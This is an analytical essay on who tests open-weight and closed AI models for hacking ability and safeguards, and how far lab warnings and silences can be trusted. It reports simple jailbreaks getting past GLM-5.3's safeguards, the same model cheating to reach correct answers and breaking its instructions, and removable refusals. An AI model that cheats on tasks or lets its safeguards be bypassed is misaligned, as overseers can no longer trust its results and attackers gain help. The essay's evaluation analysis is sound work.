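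CAISI was able to test GLM-5.2 without help from its developer, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) disputed Zhipu's claim that the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private test that could not have leaked into the training data, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Open weights therefore let outsiders check the claims of the companies that release them, as well as those of closed labs.

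CAISI has a stake in its findings, since it is part of the US government, which wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones even on cost. But CAISI has also published results that are unfavorable to American companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

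Government tests have also supported OpenAI's August warning about Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both versions of Astra solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three other simulations and that both failed its hardest one.

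### Rivals as testers

Competitors can also test an open-weight model. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues) reported Anthropic's tests of Zhipu's newest model. In the tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The paper also quoted CAISI, which had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

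Anthropic had an interest in showing that a cheap competitor was dangerous and that its own safeguards worked. But anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, so publishing a false result would be risky. Zhipu can't test Claude as easily, because it can't download the model and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China.

By the end of October, about nine weeks after Zhipu released the weights, at least two more outside organisations had tested GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Irregular, a security company that also works for Anthropic, reported that the model carried out successful multistage attacks and in some cases broke its instructions (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*,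 2026). Irregular's report is one of the few outside findings about misbehaviour, rather than skill, in a leading open-weight model.

### What open-weight developers publish themselves

Zhipu published very little about the dangers of GLM-5.2 when it released the model in June. CAISI noted that the company had reported no results on hacking, safeguards, or whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* added that Zhipu had published no safety framework for the model.

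The same article describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, which placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it, but Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. So an outsider can confirm that a closed model's safeguards work without learning what the model could do if they failed. To learn that, the public has to rely on the lab or on the few testers who get an unrestricted version from it.

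CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without stating a malicious purpose. A reader could conclude that the model was cautious or that it had no safeguards at all, depending on whether they saw only the first result or only SaferAI's.

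In August, Zhipu took nearly the opposite approach with GLM-5.3. It said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported. Zhipu published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench and used the delay to evaluate it with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company also said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

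Zhipu's announcement closely resembled Anthropic's in April, as both described old software flaws, large totals of flaws found, access for chosen partners and a delayed release. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. Zhipu makes one of the cheap open-weight models, so it was not defending a high price against them. Advertising a dangerous skill is evidently useful to a company trying to catch up, so the same behaviour in a closed lab is weak evidence of pressure from open weights. Zhipu's change between June and August is also consistent with selective reporting, because it reported on hacking once it had an impressive result, though a more dangerous model is also a good reason to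 disclose more.

Two of the protections Zhipu announced, screening requests and monitoring the model's work, function only on a service that a company controls. Users can train away a third, the model's refusals.

Two documents from other Chinese developers had a similar limitation, dealing mainly with whether a model would give a harmful answer rather than how much that answer would help an attacker. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 described tests of whether hostile prompts could get harmful answers out of the model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a detailed safety assessment with its paper in *Nature* that September. In it, DeepSeek rated R1 alone about as safe as an older version of GPT-4o, and much safer with the company's separate risk-control system, which people who run the weights themselves might not use. Moonshot went further for K3.1 Pro, publishing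 the model's attack-writing scores from before and after the company removed hacking material from the training data.

OpenAI had set a more demanding example in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. It assumed that someone would retrain the model to cause harm, so its researchers tried this first. They trained one version on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and another to solve capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" risk threshold in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models, even after this training. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the weights.

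This is a better test for an open-weight model than asking whether the standard version refuses a request. Documents on open-weight models still leave gaps. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) complain that developers often fail to say how much dangerous material they removed from the training data, so researchers can't easily compare how well the method works. OpenAI's worst-case test was relatively easy to publish because the result was reassuring. A developer that found its retrained model was as dangerous as the best closed ones would have to choose between releasing the model and being candid about the result.

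### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Readers can't check most announcements themselves, so they have to judge them partly by how labs tend to behave. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how marketing and suppression affect that judgement.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that labs raise alarms about 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. They issue 24 true alarms and 14 false ones, so a model that gets an alarm has a 63% chance (24 in 38) of being dangerous. They stay silent about 6 dangerous models and 56 safe ones, so a model that gets no alarm still has about a 10% chance (6 in 62) of being dangerous.

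Suppose labs use alarms as marketing and issue them for half of all safe models. Or suppose they suppress bad news, reporting only 40% of real dangers and raising false alarms about only 5% of safe models.

| Behaviour | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 24 | 14 | 63% | 10% |
| Marketing | 24 | 35 | 41% | 15% |
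| Suppression | 12 | 3.5 | 77% | 21% |

Warnings about dangerous capabilities are less informative when labs use them as marketing. When labs suppress bad news, the absence of a warning is less reassuring, but a warning is more believable because a lab that is reluctant to share bad news rarely does so without cause.

If labs behave as the selection hypothesis predicts, readers need to treat findings about hacking differently from findings about deception. The chance of danger would be 41% when a lab raises an alarm about hacking, and 21% when a lab reports nothing about deception. Someone who reacted to the hype by ignoring labs altogether would worry too little about misbehaviour, where a lab's silence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

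An independent test helps in both cases. Suppose it detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. After a marketing alarm, a positive result would raise the chance of danger from 41% to 86%, and a negative one would cut it to 7%. After a suppressing lab's silence, a positive result would raise the chance from 21% to 71%, and a negative one would cut it to 3%. These figures assume that the tester's errors are independent of the lab's. If the tester uses only examples chosen by the lab, or depends on the lab for its next contract, its result adds less information.

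In the example, a capability is also either dangerous or not. The dispute over Mythos was mostly about how dangerous it was, and a single warning could be right about the skill but wrong about how soon it would cause harm.

### Distortions in the public record

The public has more detailed information about the dangers of most closed models than of open ones, even though open ones are easier to test. Anthropic's recent system cards run to hundreds of pages, while the public had to rely on outsiders for any results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, said in July that independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". Open-weight developers also seldom learn of incidents involving models run on other people's computers. Someone who judged only by the number of published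 warnings would therefore conclude that closed models are more dangerous.

The tests of GLM-5.3 show that outsiders can fill much of this gap when a model attracts enough attention. Routine government tests would cover models that attract less. They would be most useful before the weights come out, as with Kimi K3, because the developer can still change the release if the results are bad. Testers also need to try removing the safeguards. CAISI did not do this with GLM-5.2 and described its results on safeguards as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

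Outside testers also pay far more attention to hacking skill than to loss of control. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks to compare open and closed models and warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, software, science, mathematics, hijacking and refusals, but not on whether it deceived its users or tried to evade oversight. Hacking is easier to score, because a model either retrieves a hidden piece of text or doesn't. Judging misbehaviour takes more interpretation, and some of the most important cases happen inside a lab, where only the lab has the records.

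CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The public therefore knows that GLM-5.2 answers more of these questions than American models do, but not how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

To find out whether a closed model misbehaves, outside investigators need access to the lab's records, as METR and Redwood Research had in the Hugging Face case. With open-weight models, researchers can already study the weights and run as many trials as they can afford, so their main limits are money and time. More hacking tests won't reveal whether either kind of model misbehaves.

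Even tests of the same skill are often hard to compare. AISI has published scores of both 73% and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, apparently because the sets of tasks differed. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. CAISI, which measured general ability, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the best American models, while AISI, which measured only short hacking tasks, put it five months behind. A headline about "the gap" would rarely mention that difference.

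Test scores also depend on the software around a model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes one test in which GLM-5.2 scored 39%, slightly better than two set-ups using Anthropic's coding tool. A purpose-built system from Semgrep, the company that ran the test, scored between 53% and 61%. A lab or a critic can therefore make a model look strong or weak by choosing which tools to test it with.

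*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) reported that disagreement over how to measure AI risk was slowing efforts to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Testers could reduce this disagreement by running closed and open models on the same tasks, with the same tools and token limits, and by stating whether the safeguards were on. Publishing transcripts, as AISLE did, lets others find mistakes. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

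Finally, some people have heard so many warnings that they discount them all. Say that in the invented example, a company takes precautions only when it puts the chance of danger above 50%. If it wrongly believes that labs issue warnings as marketing, it will put the chance at 41% after an alarm and do nothing, although the correct figure is 63%. Each exaggerated warning therefore makes people less likely to believe the next lab that has a real danger to report.

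A record of how earlier warnings turned out could solve this problem, which more warnings can't do. It would include OpenAI's exaggerated fears about GPT-2 and the claims about Mythos Preview and Astra that AISI's tests supported. Labs could make the record easier to keep by saying when they expect their predictions to come true, as Anthropic did when it forecast how soon others would match Mythos, and by reporting the tests in which a feared ability didn't appear.
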